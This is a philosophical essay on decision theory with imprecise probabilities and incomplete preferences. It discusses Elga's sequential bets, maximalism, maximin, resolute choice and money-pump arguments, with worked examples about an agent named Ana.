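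Troffaes suggests another reason. In one of his examples, no single alternative beats a particular option, but choosing randomly between two others, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, is better. He concludes that "perhaps" the first option should not count as optimal. This is persuasive if the person has a way to randomise. Otherwise, it faces Bradley's objection to judging an option by a larger menu than the real one. It also doesn't count against the passion fruit purchases, because no randomised package beats them.

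The remaining argument for a common quantization is the idea behind Levi's objection to refusing both of his gambles, which is that a rational choice should be best from at least one point of view the person takes seriously. Ana can defend her two refusals only by saying that no single replacement is better from all the points of view she takes seriously. That defence is awkward, but she need not admit that she has wasted money. The case for requiring a common quantization is therefore much weaker here than for the two sellers.

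### Permitted acts, forbidden combinations

Another approach is to judge whole packages of choices first, then judge each part by the packages it belongs to. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends a general view of this kind in ethics, called *maximalism*. One option *entails* another if a person cannot do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. A *maximal* option is, roughly, a complete course of action, specified so fully that adding detail would change nothing that matters. Maximalism applies the test of what is right directly only to maximal options. Any other option is permissible if and only if some permissible maximal option entails it.

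Portmore supports this with the case of a doctor who can cure a patient by injecting two drugs at once, one with each hand. Either drug alone would kill the patient, and with neither he would be in pain for the rest of his life. The doctor has a grudge against him and is going to give him only one. So if she gave him either drug, she would not give him the other, and he would die. Judged by its own consequences, each injection is wrong. But she ought to give him both drugs, which requires giving him each one. Portmore concludes that each injection is permissible because it is part of a permissible whole.

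The reverse does not hold, since a part can be permissible when a whole that contains it is not. A father may feed his daughter, but he may not feed her broken glass, even though doing so includes feeding her.

The best-known case in this debate is Professor Procrastinate, from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would never get a review, which is the worst outcome. Jackson and Pargetter are *actualists*, who judge an option by what the person would in fact do if he took it. On their view, he ought to decline, and he also ought to accept and write. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that he can still do everything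 he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would accept and not write, so he would have had no reason to decline.

Portmore thinks whether the professor may accept depends on what he can control now. If a firm resolution today would get the review written, he may accept, because accepting is part of accepting and writing. If nothing he does today would get it written, accepting and writing is not one of his options, and he should decline. Much of this dispute disappears when the acts are simultaneous. Portmore reports that Jackson now agrees that someone who ought to raise both arms at once ought to raise the left one.

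Two acts can each belong to a permissible whole even if no permissible whole contains both. Joe Horton's "All or Nothing Problem" (2017) has this structure. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a version in which two children are about to die and a bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose his arms, or save both and lose his arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Leaving the first child is part of doing nothing, and rescuing the second is part of rescuing both, but no permissible course of action combines the two.

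Ana's weather tickets fit the same pattern. Buying only the rain ticket is best under some quantizations, and buying only the dry ticket is best under others, so maximalism permits each purchase but forbids the package of both. If she buys both, her mistake is combining them, not making either purchase. The tickets are alike in every way that matters, so if one purchase were wrong, the other would be too, and she would have been obliged to buy neither. But she could rationally have bought just one.

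If utility is additive and the problems do not affect one another, judging packages first never changes which individual options the permissive rule allows. An option that is best in its own problem under some quantization can be combined with options that are best in the other problems under the same quantization. By the overlap test, the resulting package is also best under that quantization. So every option that the rule allows on its own belongs to some package that the rule allows. Conversely, every option in an allowed package is allowed on its own. People who judge options separately and people who judge packages first can therefore disagree only about which options may be combined.

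The All or Nothing Problem raises a further question about what people should do once they have ruled out the best option. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that a bystander who is not going to save both should save neither, which is hard to accept. Horton proposes that anyone willing to give up his arms to save one child is obliged to save both. Pummer objects that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, because anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it. Horton's proposal also implies that people who are unwilling to help are required to do less.

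Pummer instead denies that someone who has ruled out one permissible option must always choose another permissible option over a wrong one. Suppose a person can save a hundred children by pressing one button, or the same hundred and another child's foot by pressing a second. Either button will also drop her into a pit of red-hot coals. She may press neither, and it would be wrong to save the hundred without the foot. But it would be absurd to tell her that she must let the hundred die unless she saves the foot too. Pummer says she has a *conditional permission* to save the hundred if she won't save the foot.

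Something similar might be true of Ana if she were determined to buy the dry ticket. Adding the rain ticket would then be best under some quantizations, so she might be conditionally permitted to add it. But that would not make buying both rational, because while she is still at the counter, only her stubbornness stops her from giving up the dry ticket.

### How much belongs to one package?

If a package can contain two tickets, perhaps it can contain every choice in a person's life. A single quantization would then have to support all of them, and an idle bet today might restrict seemingly unrelated choices. People whose evidence supports no exact numbers would have to choose as though they had picked some.

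Some of the freedom they would lose is not worth keeping. Suppose Ana can buy up to nineteen identical tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, priced at $0.41, $0.42 and so on up to $0.59. If each choice is judged separately, she may buy or refuse any ticket, which allows 524,288 packages. Only twenty of them have a common quantization, those in which she picks a cut-off and buys every ticket below it. In each of the other 524,268, she buys one ticket and refuses an identical cheaper one, so the requirement rules out only packages that waste money.

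Many unrelated choices also face no new restriction. If every probability of rain in Ana's range can be combined with every value of passion fruit in its range, her bets on the weather don't limit what she may pay for fruit. Levi's theory guarantees that they can be combined this way.

The objection is more serious when a person's set links two subjects. One of the two medical experts discussed earlier thinks that an allergy and sunshine are each less than half likely, while the other thinks that each is more than half likely. Suppose Ana's set contains these two opinions and nothing in between. She must choose between the treatment for patients with the allergy and the one for patients without it. She can also pay $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is sunny.

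If each decision is judged separately, Ana may choose either treatment and may buy or refuse the ticket, a fifty-cent bet on the sun. But buying the ticket is best only according to the expert who thinks the allergy is likely, so if one quantization must govern both choices, buying it commits her to the treatment for allergic patients. As Troffaes notes, the permissive rule allows fewer options as a person's beliefs become more exact. Buying the ticket narrows Ana's options as evidence that one expert is mistaken would, although she has learned nothing about either expert.

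If she buys the ticket and chooses the other treatment, no alternative package is better according to both experts. So she can keep her freedom if the only requirement on large packages is that no alternative beats them. People who prefer the permissive rule need some limit on what counts as a package.

Levi's distinction between facing problems jointly and considering them hypothetically is too coarse to supply one. Ana may choose the treatment and buy the ticket on the same afternoon without thinking of them together. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter say that the right set of options depends on the question being asked. "Should Ana buy the ticket?" and "What should Ana do this afternoon?" can then have different answers without contradiction, but she still has to decide which answer to act on.

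Pettigrew and colleagues likewise allow that a reason for rejecting a whole plan need not be a reason for rejecting any option in it. But their way of applying the permissive rule makes the problem of scope worse, because it covers choices a person might face as well as those she does face. They ask how someone who follows one probability assignment through every possible decision problem differs from someone who has exact probabilities and was free to adopt any that her evidence allowed. They answer that the first person, unlike the second, still finds some options incomparable. But this difference would be hard to see from her choices.

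Portmore's account of options suggests a more definite limit. He holds that people have an option only if they control whether they take it. His example is a golfer who can decide whether to tee off but slices the ball half the time, however hard he tries not to. Teeing off without slicing is not one of the golfer's options, even when he manages it. On this account, Ana's package would contain whatever her present intentions can settle, including both tickets and the treatment, but no other choices. Anna Mahtani has proposed a different limit for choices spread over time. It restricts what counts as a sequence under the proposal that Elga calls "Sequence" in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

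A limit based on control would keep today's idle bet from governing the rest of Ana's life, but oddly, it would give her more freedom if she were as unreliable as Professor Procrastinate. The better she is at carrying out her plans, the more of her future she can settle now, and the more choices a single quantization has to support.

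## What changes when the choices come one after another?

When Ana has all her decisions in front of her, she can compare whole packages and pick a good one. If the choices come one after another, she can't do this, because at the first choice she can act only on the first problem, and by the second she can no longer change what she did.

### Elga's two bets

Elga builds the best-known argument about such cases on two bets that depend on the same uncertain proposition, H:

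- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A bookmaker offers Ana Bet A and, as soon as she has answered, Bet B. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, every dollar matters equally to her, and nothing changes her opinion of H in between. Her probability for H, *p*, can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected gain from taking A is

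−10*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 25*p*

and the expected gain from taking B is 25*p* − 10. Refusing A is therefore best only if *p* is 0.6 or more, and refusing B is best only if *p* is 0.4 or less. The permissive rule allows each refusal, because Ana's range includes probabilities of both kinds. But no quantization makes both refusals best, and taking both bets gains her $5 for certain.

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would take at least one of the bets, but not necessarily both. If Ana were confident of H, she might reasonably prefer B alone. He admits that he has no further argument for this view, and asks readers to imagine vividly someone who refuses both bets. Not everyone shares his reaction. A general supposedly defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a certain pair of bets, and Elga quotes Teddy Seidenfeld's reply that he was "sure that cowards may be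 rational."

The ban on dominated options does not settle whether Ana can rationally refuse both bets. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the ban applies to options on a single menu, and no menu here includes refusing both. At the first choice, Ana can take A or refuse it, and either way she still has to decide about B.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities, because no plausible rule for people with inexact probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Two people with the same evidence might still rationally have different probabilities, as long as each has an exact one.

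### Four rules that would forbid refusing both

Under the *midpoint rule*, people bet as if their probability were in the middle of its range. Ana's midpoint is 0.45. Both bets have a positive expected gain at that probability, so she takes both. Elga objects that the rule defeats the purpose of imprecise probabilities. Under the rule, Ana values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, but it is odd that her evidence should support an exact price if it is too thin to support an exact probability.

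Elga originally thought that the midpoint rule at least made people bet as if they had exact probabilities. Elga (2012) withdraws this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits the correction to the philosopher Sarah Moss. The election with three candidates shows why the claim fails. If each candidate's probability ranges from 0 to 0.5, each midpoint is 0.25, and the three add up to only 0.75. Ana would sell a $1 ticket on each candidate for $0.30, so she would collect $0.90 and have to pay out $1 whoever wins.

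She could avoid such losses by picking one exact probability from her set and following it in every decision. But Cian Dorr, quoted in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013), argues that it is then hard to explain how she differs from someone who has that exact probability.

Under another proposal, which Elga calls *Narrow*, when Ana refuses A, she discards every probability under which refusing was a mistake. Her range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, so bet B has an expected gain of at least $5 and she has to take it. Elga objects that choices are not evidence. Suppose Ana could reasonably go out in either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that is not waterproof. According to Narrow, she should become confident of rain if she puts on the poncho and confident of dry weather if she puts on the jacket, even though she has learned only what she is wearing.

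*Plan* does not change Ana's beliefs. When she refuses A, she also forms a plan to take B, and rationality requires her to carry it out unless something unforeseen happens. Elga tests this on Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise probability for H. *Plan* forbids Sally to refuse B if she has already refused A, but allows it if the bookmaker only ever offers her B. Her beliefs about H and the financial consequences of each option are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require different things of her. If breaking a plan upset Sally, the situations would differ, but then she would care about something besides money. If it does not upset her, he thinks a ban on breaking plans is no more plausible than a ban on breaking mirrors.

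According to *Sequence*, each refusal is rational but the two together are not. Elga objects that this also treats Sally's situations differently. To be perfectly rational, she would have to avoid irrational sequences as well as irrational acts, so refusing B would count against her only if she had already refused A. (The original article had the situations the wrong way round here because two words, "first" and "second", had changed places. The errata corrects this, but not the same slip in a sentence about Plan.)

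This objection seems weaker against Sequence than against Plan. Under Sequence, Sally may refuse B in both situations. Only the pair of refusals is irrational, and if she never had a chance to take A, there is no pair. But Sequence doesn't help her decide what to do once she has refused A, because it implies both that she may refuse B and that doing so would complete an irrational sequence. Sud sets such proposals aside because he thinks a decision rule should assess each choice as it comes.

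Some philosophers defend assessing decisions together. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, names Brian Weatherson, who applies a version of the permissive rule to sets of decisions, and Robert Williams, who endorses Weatherson's approach.

### Keeping track of earlier bets

Weirich's advice to keep track of bets already made does not help Ana in Elga's example. If she has refused A, she holds no bet and her wealth is unchanged.

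When the rain tickets are priced at $0.55, she has a bet to keep track of, but it adds the same amount to both of her remaining options. Buying the dry ticket is therefore still strictly best whenever the probability of rain is below 0.45.

The advice has more effect on someone who follows the maximin rule, because for her one bet can insure another. Suppose her probability for rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The dry ticket alone has a lowest expected gain of −$0.15, so she would refuse it. But if she already holds the rain ticket, stopping there has a lowest expected gain of −$0.15, while adding the dry ticket loses her exactly $0.10. She therefore has to buy it. Tracking raises her lowest expected gain once she has the rain ticket, but to avoid buying that ticket in the first place, she has to consider the second purchase in advance.

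### Looking ahead

A person who makes *look-ahead choices* predicts what she will do later and takes that into account when choosing now. In his original article, Elga listed maximin among the rules that can allow both refusals. Seidenfeld challenged this in correspondence with him, and Sahlin and Weirich independently defended maximin in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga accepts in his errata that they are right.

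Ana works backwards from Bet B, using her original range of 0.1 to 0.8 for H:

| What she did about A | What she does about B | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Took it | Takes it | $5 |
| Took it | Refuses it | −$5 |
| Refused it | Takes it | −$7.50 |
| Refused it | Refuses it | $0 |

She will make the same choice about B as she made about A. Her choice at the start is therefore between a minimum of $5 and a minimum of nothing, so she takes A and then B.

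This result also holds for Sally. If she follows maximin, she refuses B whether she has refused A or was never offered it, and she takes B only if she already holds A. Mahtani notes that holding A changes the situation even for someone who cares only about money, because B is risky alone but safe in combination with A.

Chandler proves that looking ahead keeps Ana from refusing both bets, whatever her range of probabilities for H. Suppose the range runs from *a* to *b*. If *a* is above 0.4, B has a positive expected gain throughout the range, so she would take B after refusing A. If *a* is 0.4 or less, refusing A has an expected gain of at most zero when the probability of H is *a*, whatever she then does about B. She therefore takes A, which gives her a lowest expected gain of at least $5, because she can always add B and will decline it only if A alone has a lowest expected gain of $5 or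 more. The proof assumes that Ana knows her own beliefs and is sure that her opinion of H will not change, that she will remember her first choice, and that she will make the second one rationally.

Maximin has other problems. Elga notes in his errata that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a result he credits to Seidenfeld. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of Ana's sight, and she can pay $4 for a bet that pays $10 if it landed heads. The bet has an expected gain of $1. A friend who has seen the coin and knows whether H is true offers to tell her for free whether the two "match", meaning heads with H true or tails with H false.

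If they match, the coin landed heads exactly if H is true, so Ana's probability for heads changes from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8. If they do not match, the range is 0.2 to 0.9. The bet's lowest expected gain is then −$3 in the first case and −$2 in the second, so she would refuse the bet whatever the friend said. Ana can predict this before she hears the answer, so under maximin she should pay up to $1 not to hear it.

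Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, makes the more basic objection that maximin gives people a complete ranking of their options, even though imprecise probabilities are partly meant to allow for people who cannot rank them all.

### Why looking ahead does not rescue the permissive rule

The permissive rule does not settle what Ana will do about Bet B. If she has taken A, adding B leaves her with a certain gain of $5, while stopping has an expected gain of 15 − 25*p*, which is higher if *p* is below 0.4. If she has refused A, she is equally free to take or refuse B. Mahtani concludes that Ana cannot work out her later choice from the rule and her attitudes, though she could with maximin. Chandler proves that the permissive rule and the unbeaten standard still allow her to refuse both bets.

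Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take B, whatever she does about A. Then B adds the same amount to the expected gain of taking A and of refusing it, so looking ahead to B doesn't change how those two options compare. Refusing A is still best if *p* is at least 0.6, and when B arrives, refusing it is still best if *p* is at most 0.4.

Her predictions can make a difference if they depend on what she does first. Suppose she is sure that she would take B after taking A and refuse B after refusing A. Her choice is then between $5 and nothing under every quantization, so the rule requires her to take A. If she instead trusts herself to take B in any case, she may refuse A, since B alone has an expected gain of up to $10. But once B is offered, the rule lets her refuse it too. Perversely, the rule protects her from refusing both bets if she expects to refuse both, but not if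 she trusts herself to take the second.

### Can people predict their own choices?

Mahtani mainly objects to look-ahead choice itself, whatever rule a person combines it with, because she thinks people with imprecise probabilities usually cannot predict how they will bet. If Ana's probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and someone offers her a $1 ticket on H for $0.45, she may buy it on a whim, but she could just as easily refuse. Mahtani compares this to seeing a large jar of sweets briefly and having to guess whether it contains at least 150. A person might toss a coin or go by a passing feeling, so even someone who knew all her evidence could not predict her answer.

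According to Mahtani, this instability is typical of the cases that lead philosophers to accept imprecise probabilities. The look-ahead defence removes the instability by assuming that Ana follows a rule that fixes every choice, and that she knows she does. Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still allows unstable betting.

Narrow fails this test. Suppose Ana buys two $1 tickets on H, one for $0.50 and one for $0.51. The betting slips blow away, and when the bookmaker repeats the offers five minutes later, she refuses both. Mahtani finds nothing irrational in this. But under Narrow, buying the $0.51 ticket would have raised the bottom of Ana's range to 0.51, so refusing the $0.50 ticket the second time would be irrational.

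Plan and Sequence can be acceptable if they apply only to some series of choices. Mahtani suggests that a series might count as a sequence only if the person expects to carry it out or sees its parts as belonging to one larger action. Elga's two bets would then form a sequence, but the two rounds of ticket-buying would not.

Mahtani's objection shows that look-ahead maximin is a poor description of most people with vague opinions, but it is a weaker objection to maximin as a standard of rationality. Someone who had adopted the rule could predict her own bets, and her imprecision would still show in other ways, for instance if she always preferred known odds to unknown ones. Mahtani allows that people with imprecise probabilities typically, but not necessarily, bet unstably. A person might, for example, habitually accept every bet that her evidence leaves open.

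But people who have never heard of maximin can also see that refusing both of Elga's bets is foolish, and the look-ahead defence does not explain this. Mahtani argues that Elga's view does not explain it either. That view requires rational people to have exact probabilities and bet accordingly, and because nearly everyone's betting is unstable, it would make nearly everyone irrational in the everyday sense.

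### A rule that looks only forward

Sud tries to combine the freedom of the permissive rule with foresight. Under his rule, Ana ignores her past choices and considers only the packages she can still complete. The option she chooses now must belong to at least one package with a common quantization. If any option guarantees her such a package whichever permitted choices she makes later, she must choose one that does.

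Taking A is safe in this sense, because taking both bets is best if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking A alone is best if *p* is 0.4 or less. Refusing A is not safe, because Sally might go on to refuse B. She therefore has to take A, but can then either take or refuse B. She may refuse B in both of her situations, since the rule doesn't depend on what she did before.

Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-option bets on a single proposition. The proof relies on the last bet that Ana's beliefs leave open. At that bet's break-even probability, its two options are equally good, and Sud shows that in every earlier bet the rule makes her choose an option that is best at that same probability. In Elga's series, the last open bet is B, which breaks even at 0.4, and at 0.4 she should take A. If the bookmaker offered B first, the last open bet would be A, which breaks even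 at 0.6, and she would have to take B.

Sud does not mind that the order matters, but the effect can be extreme. Suppose Ana wins $1,000 on the first bet if H is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, and the last bet is a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. If the ticket costs $0.30, she has to refuse the large bet, because it has a negative expected gain when *p* is 0.3. If the ticket costs $0.70, she has to take the large bet. Whether she risked $1,000 would depend on the price of a trivial ticket, even though that price is not evidence about H.

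The approach also breaks down when people have more than two options at a time. In Sud's example, Michael is on a game show and chooses one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6. What is behind each door depends on whether a proposition is true, and for him its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives his total winnings, first if the proposition is true and then if it is false.

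| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

Each of Doors 4 to 6 is best at some probability, so Michael may choose any of them in the second round. But whether the proposition is true or false, Doors 2 and 6 together are better than Doors 1 and 5 or Doors 3 and 5, and Doors 1 and 6 are better than Doors 2 and 4. So whichever door he opens first, he might end up with a dominated package.

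Sud concludes that this example repairs Elga's argument. But the example is not a problem for a person who combines look-ahead choice with maximin. She would choose Door 6 in the second round whatever she chose first, so she would start with Door 3 and win at least $9.

### Identifying with one probability, and indeterminate permission

As Bradley describes Moss's theory, a person with imprecise probabilities identifies with one probability assignment in her set and acts on it. She can later switch to another, but she rarely does, and never as part of a strategy. Elga's bets come so close together that Ana will normally use the same assignment for both, and no single assignment lets her refuse both.

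According to Mahtani, Moss also thinks that someone who refuses both bets need not be irrational if she genuinely changes her mind between them. Signs of a genuine change include a long interval and real mental effort. This defence seems plausible for an agonising decision, but it doesn't cover someone who refuses two bets within a minute over a question that hardly matters to her.

Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) starts from a theory of vague language. On that theory, a vague claim is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and indeterminate if it is true on only some. Rinard treats the probability assignments in a person's set the same way. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to all of them. If it is permissible according to only some, it is indeterminate whether the act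 is permissible.

It is therefore indeterminate whether Ana may refuse A, and likewise for B, but she determinately may not refuse both. Under every assignment at least one of the refusals is a mistake, so if she refuses both, she has certainly made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which refusal it was. This account avoids saying that two permissible acts add up to an impermissible one, and it gives the same verdict on Sally's refusal of B in both situations. However, it gives her little useful advice, since she still has to decide about B.

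Bradley objects that Sud, Moss and Rinard all rule out a reasonable dislike of unknown odds. In his example, a person chooses between Ellsberg's E1 and E2 for one draw from the urn, then between E3 and E4 for another draw after the first marble is put back. Someone who prefers known odds will choose E1 and E4. But both choices are best only if the probability of black is exactly 1/3, and if E2 carries even the slightest bonus, no probability makes both best. Ellsberg's problem is a common reason for using sets of probabilities, so Bradley thinks a theory that uses them should allow these choices.

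The bonuses also weaken his objection. If E2 and E3 each pay an extra $1 regardless of the colour drawn, their combined expected value is $102 whatever the urn contains, compared with $100 for E1 and E4. The draws are separate, so E2 and E3 could still pay less than E1 and E4. But a person who values every dollar equally prefers E2 and E3 under every quantization, so a rule that allowed E1 and E4 would let her choose a package that is worse under all of them.

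Bradley says that maximin recommends E1 and E4 with or without looking ahead, which is true if the person judges each bet alone. But look-ahead maximin handled Elga's bets by adding up the results of both choices. If it does the same here, E2 followed by E3 has an expected value of $100 under every quantization, the same as E1 followed by E4, so the two pairs tie. With the bonuses, look-ahead maximin requires E2 and E3, so it too rules out the choices that Bradley wants to allow.

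### Keeping to a plan

Ana can also avoid refusing both bets through *resolute choice*. She adopts a plan at the start, such as refusing A and taking B, and keeps to it even where she would choose otherwise if starting afresh. Elga names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as defenders of this approach. They argue from cases in which people who keep their plans satisfy their own desires better than people who reconsider at every step.

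Elga cites a reply by Michael Bratman, who adapts an old objection to utilitarians who follow rules even when breaking them would do more good. If a plan is valuable only because it serves Ana's desires, it is hard to see why she should follow it once it stops serving them. Bratman does give plans some weight in later work that Mahtani cites, where he holds that a rational person keeps an intention by default, as long as her view of the reasons for it has not changed.

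Bratman's objection is weaker here than in most debates about resolute choice. If Ana refuses A and plans to take B, she won't consider taking B a mistake when the time comes, because the permissive rule allows her to take it whether or not she planned to. She has to decide somehow, and following her plan keeps her from refusing both bets.

This makes it sensible for Sally to keep the plan, but it does not show that dropping it would be irrational. If the bookmaker had never offered her A, she might reasonably have decided whether to accept B by tossing a coin. Elga argues that having refused A gives her no new reason to prefer either choice. A defender of resolute choice has to say that the plan itself gives her a reason to follow it.

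Ana could treat her situation as a single choice among four policies: take both bets, take only A, take only B, or take neither. She would never choose to take neither, but choosing a policy at the start helps only if she then follows it. Unless she has some way to bind herself, this is resolute choice again. Chandler points out that being rational cannot require having such a power, because rationality does not determine which options people have.

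### Do only present attitudes matter?

Brian Hedden rejects the idea that a person's choices must fit together over time. He calls his view *time-slice rationality*: what is rational for someone at a given moment depends on her attitudes at that moment, and she is not bound by her earlier choices and plans. Bradley reports that Hedden calls a foreseeable series of choices with a bad overall result a "diachronic tragedy" and denies that it shows any irrationality.

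Sud discusses a case in which Annie decides about Bet A and her twin sister Anjali decides about Bet B. The sisters have the same beliefs, Annie collects on both bets, and Anjali cares only about how much money Annie ends up with. If both refuse, Annie misses out on a guaranteed $5, yet neither sister seems irrational. Sud takes this to suggest that it matters whether one person makes both choices. Hedden would draw the opposite lesson. The money and beliefs are the same in either case, so if the refusals are reasonable when two people make them, it is not obvious why they become unreasonable when one person makes both.

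The twins are innocent partly because they agreed on nothing in advance. Ana, however, can often decide now what she will do in a minute. If she refuses A while intending to refuse B as well, she has an intention at that moment that no quantization supports, and even a time-slice theorist can criticise it. If she refuses A while intending to take B and then refuses B on a whim, her attitudes are not at fault at any moment. Resolute choosers would call her irrational in this second case, but time-slice theorists would not. To call her irrational, Elga also has to assume that rationality covers more than her state at each moment, although his argument about Sally seems to rely on the past making no difference.

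### From bad choices to exact probabilities

Elga finally moves from choice to belief, arguing that if imprecise probabilities cannot guide action well, rational people should not have them. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that presents Elga's article cites it as a reason not to worry about an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

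In an objection that Sud summarises, Jonathan Weisberg rejects this step. If a person with exact probabilities accepts bets that together lose money for certain, the loss exposes a conflict in her beliefs, because they committed her to regarding each bet as fair. Ana's beliefs do not commit her to any view about whether A or B is a good bet on its own. If she refuses both, she has chosen badly among the options her beliefs allow, but she has not revealed contradictory beliefs.

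Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Bradley later summarized their proposal as rejecting a theory only if it requires people to accept a sure loss, not if it merely permits one. The permissive rule passes this weaker test because Ana can always satisfy the rule by picking one quantization at the start of a series and following it to the end. She doesn't have to believe that its probability for H is correct.

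## Can someone with incomplete preferences be led step by step to a worse outcome?

Imprecise utilities can cause the same trouble as imprecise probabilities, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose job A is worth 10 to Ana, and the same job with a bonus (A+) is worth 11. Job B is a different kind of work in a different city, and its value to her, *v*, could be anything from 5 to 15. She has an offer of A+. A recruiter will let her swap it for B, and then B for A. She knows about both swaps in advance.

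The first swap is best if *v* is at least 11, and the second is best if *v* is at most 10. The permissive rule allows each swap, but if Ana makes both, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

The swaps combine like the two weather tickets. The first changes the value of her job by *v* − 11 and the second changes it by 10 − *v*, so together they lower it by 1 whatever *v* is. No quantization therefore supports both. Tomorrow's weather will show which ticket was worth buying, but there may be no fact about *v* for Ana to discover.

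She could also lose much more than a bonus. Since B could be worth anything between 5 and 15, she may swap a version of job A worth 15 for B, and then swap B for a version of job A worth 5. If the recruiter can also cut the pay in job B, her losses have no limit. For example, a cut that lowers B's value by 9 leaves it worth between −4 and 6, so she may swap the version of job A worth 5 for B, and then swap B for a version of job A worth −3.

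Ana's preferences are *incomplete*, because she doesn't prefer either A+ or B to the other and isn't indifferent between them. This need not be a problem in a single choice. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the test in which a small improvement to one option fails to create a preference. They conclude that the test need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice. The recruiter's offers are harder to deal with because they involve two choices.

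### Permitted to lose, or forced to?

A *money pump* is a series of trades in which someone pays for what she could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the academic prefers. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

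If the academic considers each offer without thinking about later ones, those preferences require accepting every swap. Looking ahead would defeat the dean's simple scheme, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits even people who look ahead.

Ana does not have to make either swap. She can keep A+, or swap it for B and keep B, which she does not consider worse than A+. Gustafsson acknowledges that a recruiter hoping to profit could not rely on her to make the second swap.

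In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) traces this two-step pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang is known for the view that two goods can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her view does not remove the problem, because adding a small bonus to one of two jobs that are on a par need not make it better than the other.

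### An argument that Ana must lose

To show that incomplete preferences are irrational, Gustafsson looks for a series of offers that forces Ana to lose. He first argues that she should refuse to swap A+ for B if she knows that the offer of A will follow. The argument has four main premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, so making both swaps is irrational.
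- If a series of choices is irrational, but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still follow from it. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*. By the second swap A+ is gone, and Ana has no preference between B and A, so this swap is not irrational. The first one must be.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact does later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if Ana would go on to keep B.

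Gustafsson derives a rule of precaution from these premises. If Ana can have something for certain, she should not give it up for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it but cannot leave her with anything she prefers.

Precaution protects her from the recruiter's two swaps, but it harms her in a longer series of offers. She again starts with A+ and knows the whole series in advance. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

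| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, worth 10 | She gets the second offer |
| Second | A with lower pay, worth 9 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | B, worth *v* | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | B with lower pay, worth *v* − 1 | She keeps A+ |

Ana works backwards. At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might end up with the worse version of B. Precaution therefore requires her to accept B at the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between a job worth 9 and B, and she again has no preference. If she refuses the first offer, she might end up with the job worth 9, and she cannot end up with anything she prefers to A. So she has to accept A at the first offer and lose her bonus, although she could have kept it by refusing all four offers.

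Gustafsson needs a few more assumptions. One is that Ana expects to choose rationally later, as long as she hasn't already chosen irrationally. Another is that if she can't rank two jobs even after a small pay cut in one, she also can't rank them after some small pay cut in the other instead. The last is that preferences that force a person to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter whether anyone ever makes such offers.

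Only someone who plans ahead falls into this trap. If Ana took each offer as it came, she would refuse the first because she prefers A+ to A. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proves that no series of trades whose results are certain can force a loss on someone who chooses this way, as long as her preferences do not run in a circle as the academic's do. She could still choose trades that leave her worse off, for instance by refusing B and then accepting the worse version of it.

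One could reject the premise that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, as in the proposal Elga calls Sequence. Gustafsson argues that if only a series spread over time were irrational, Ana would do nothing wrong at any moment, and a requirement against such a series could not guide her.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley rejects decision-tree separability instead. He suggests that people with incomplete preferences follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. If Ana has given up A+ for B, the rule forbids her to then swap B for A.

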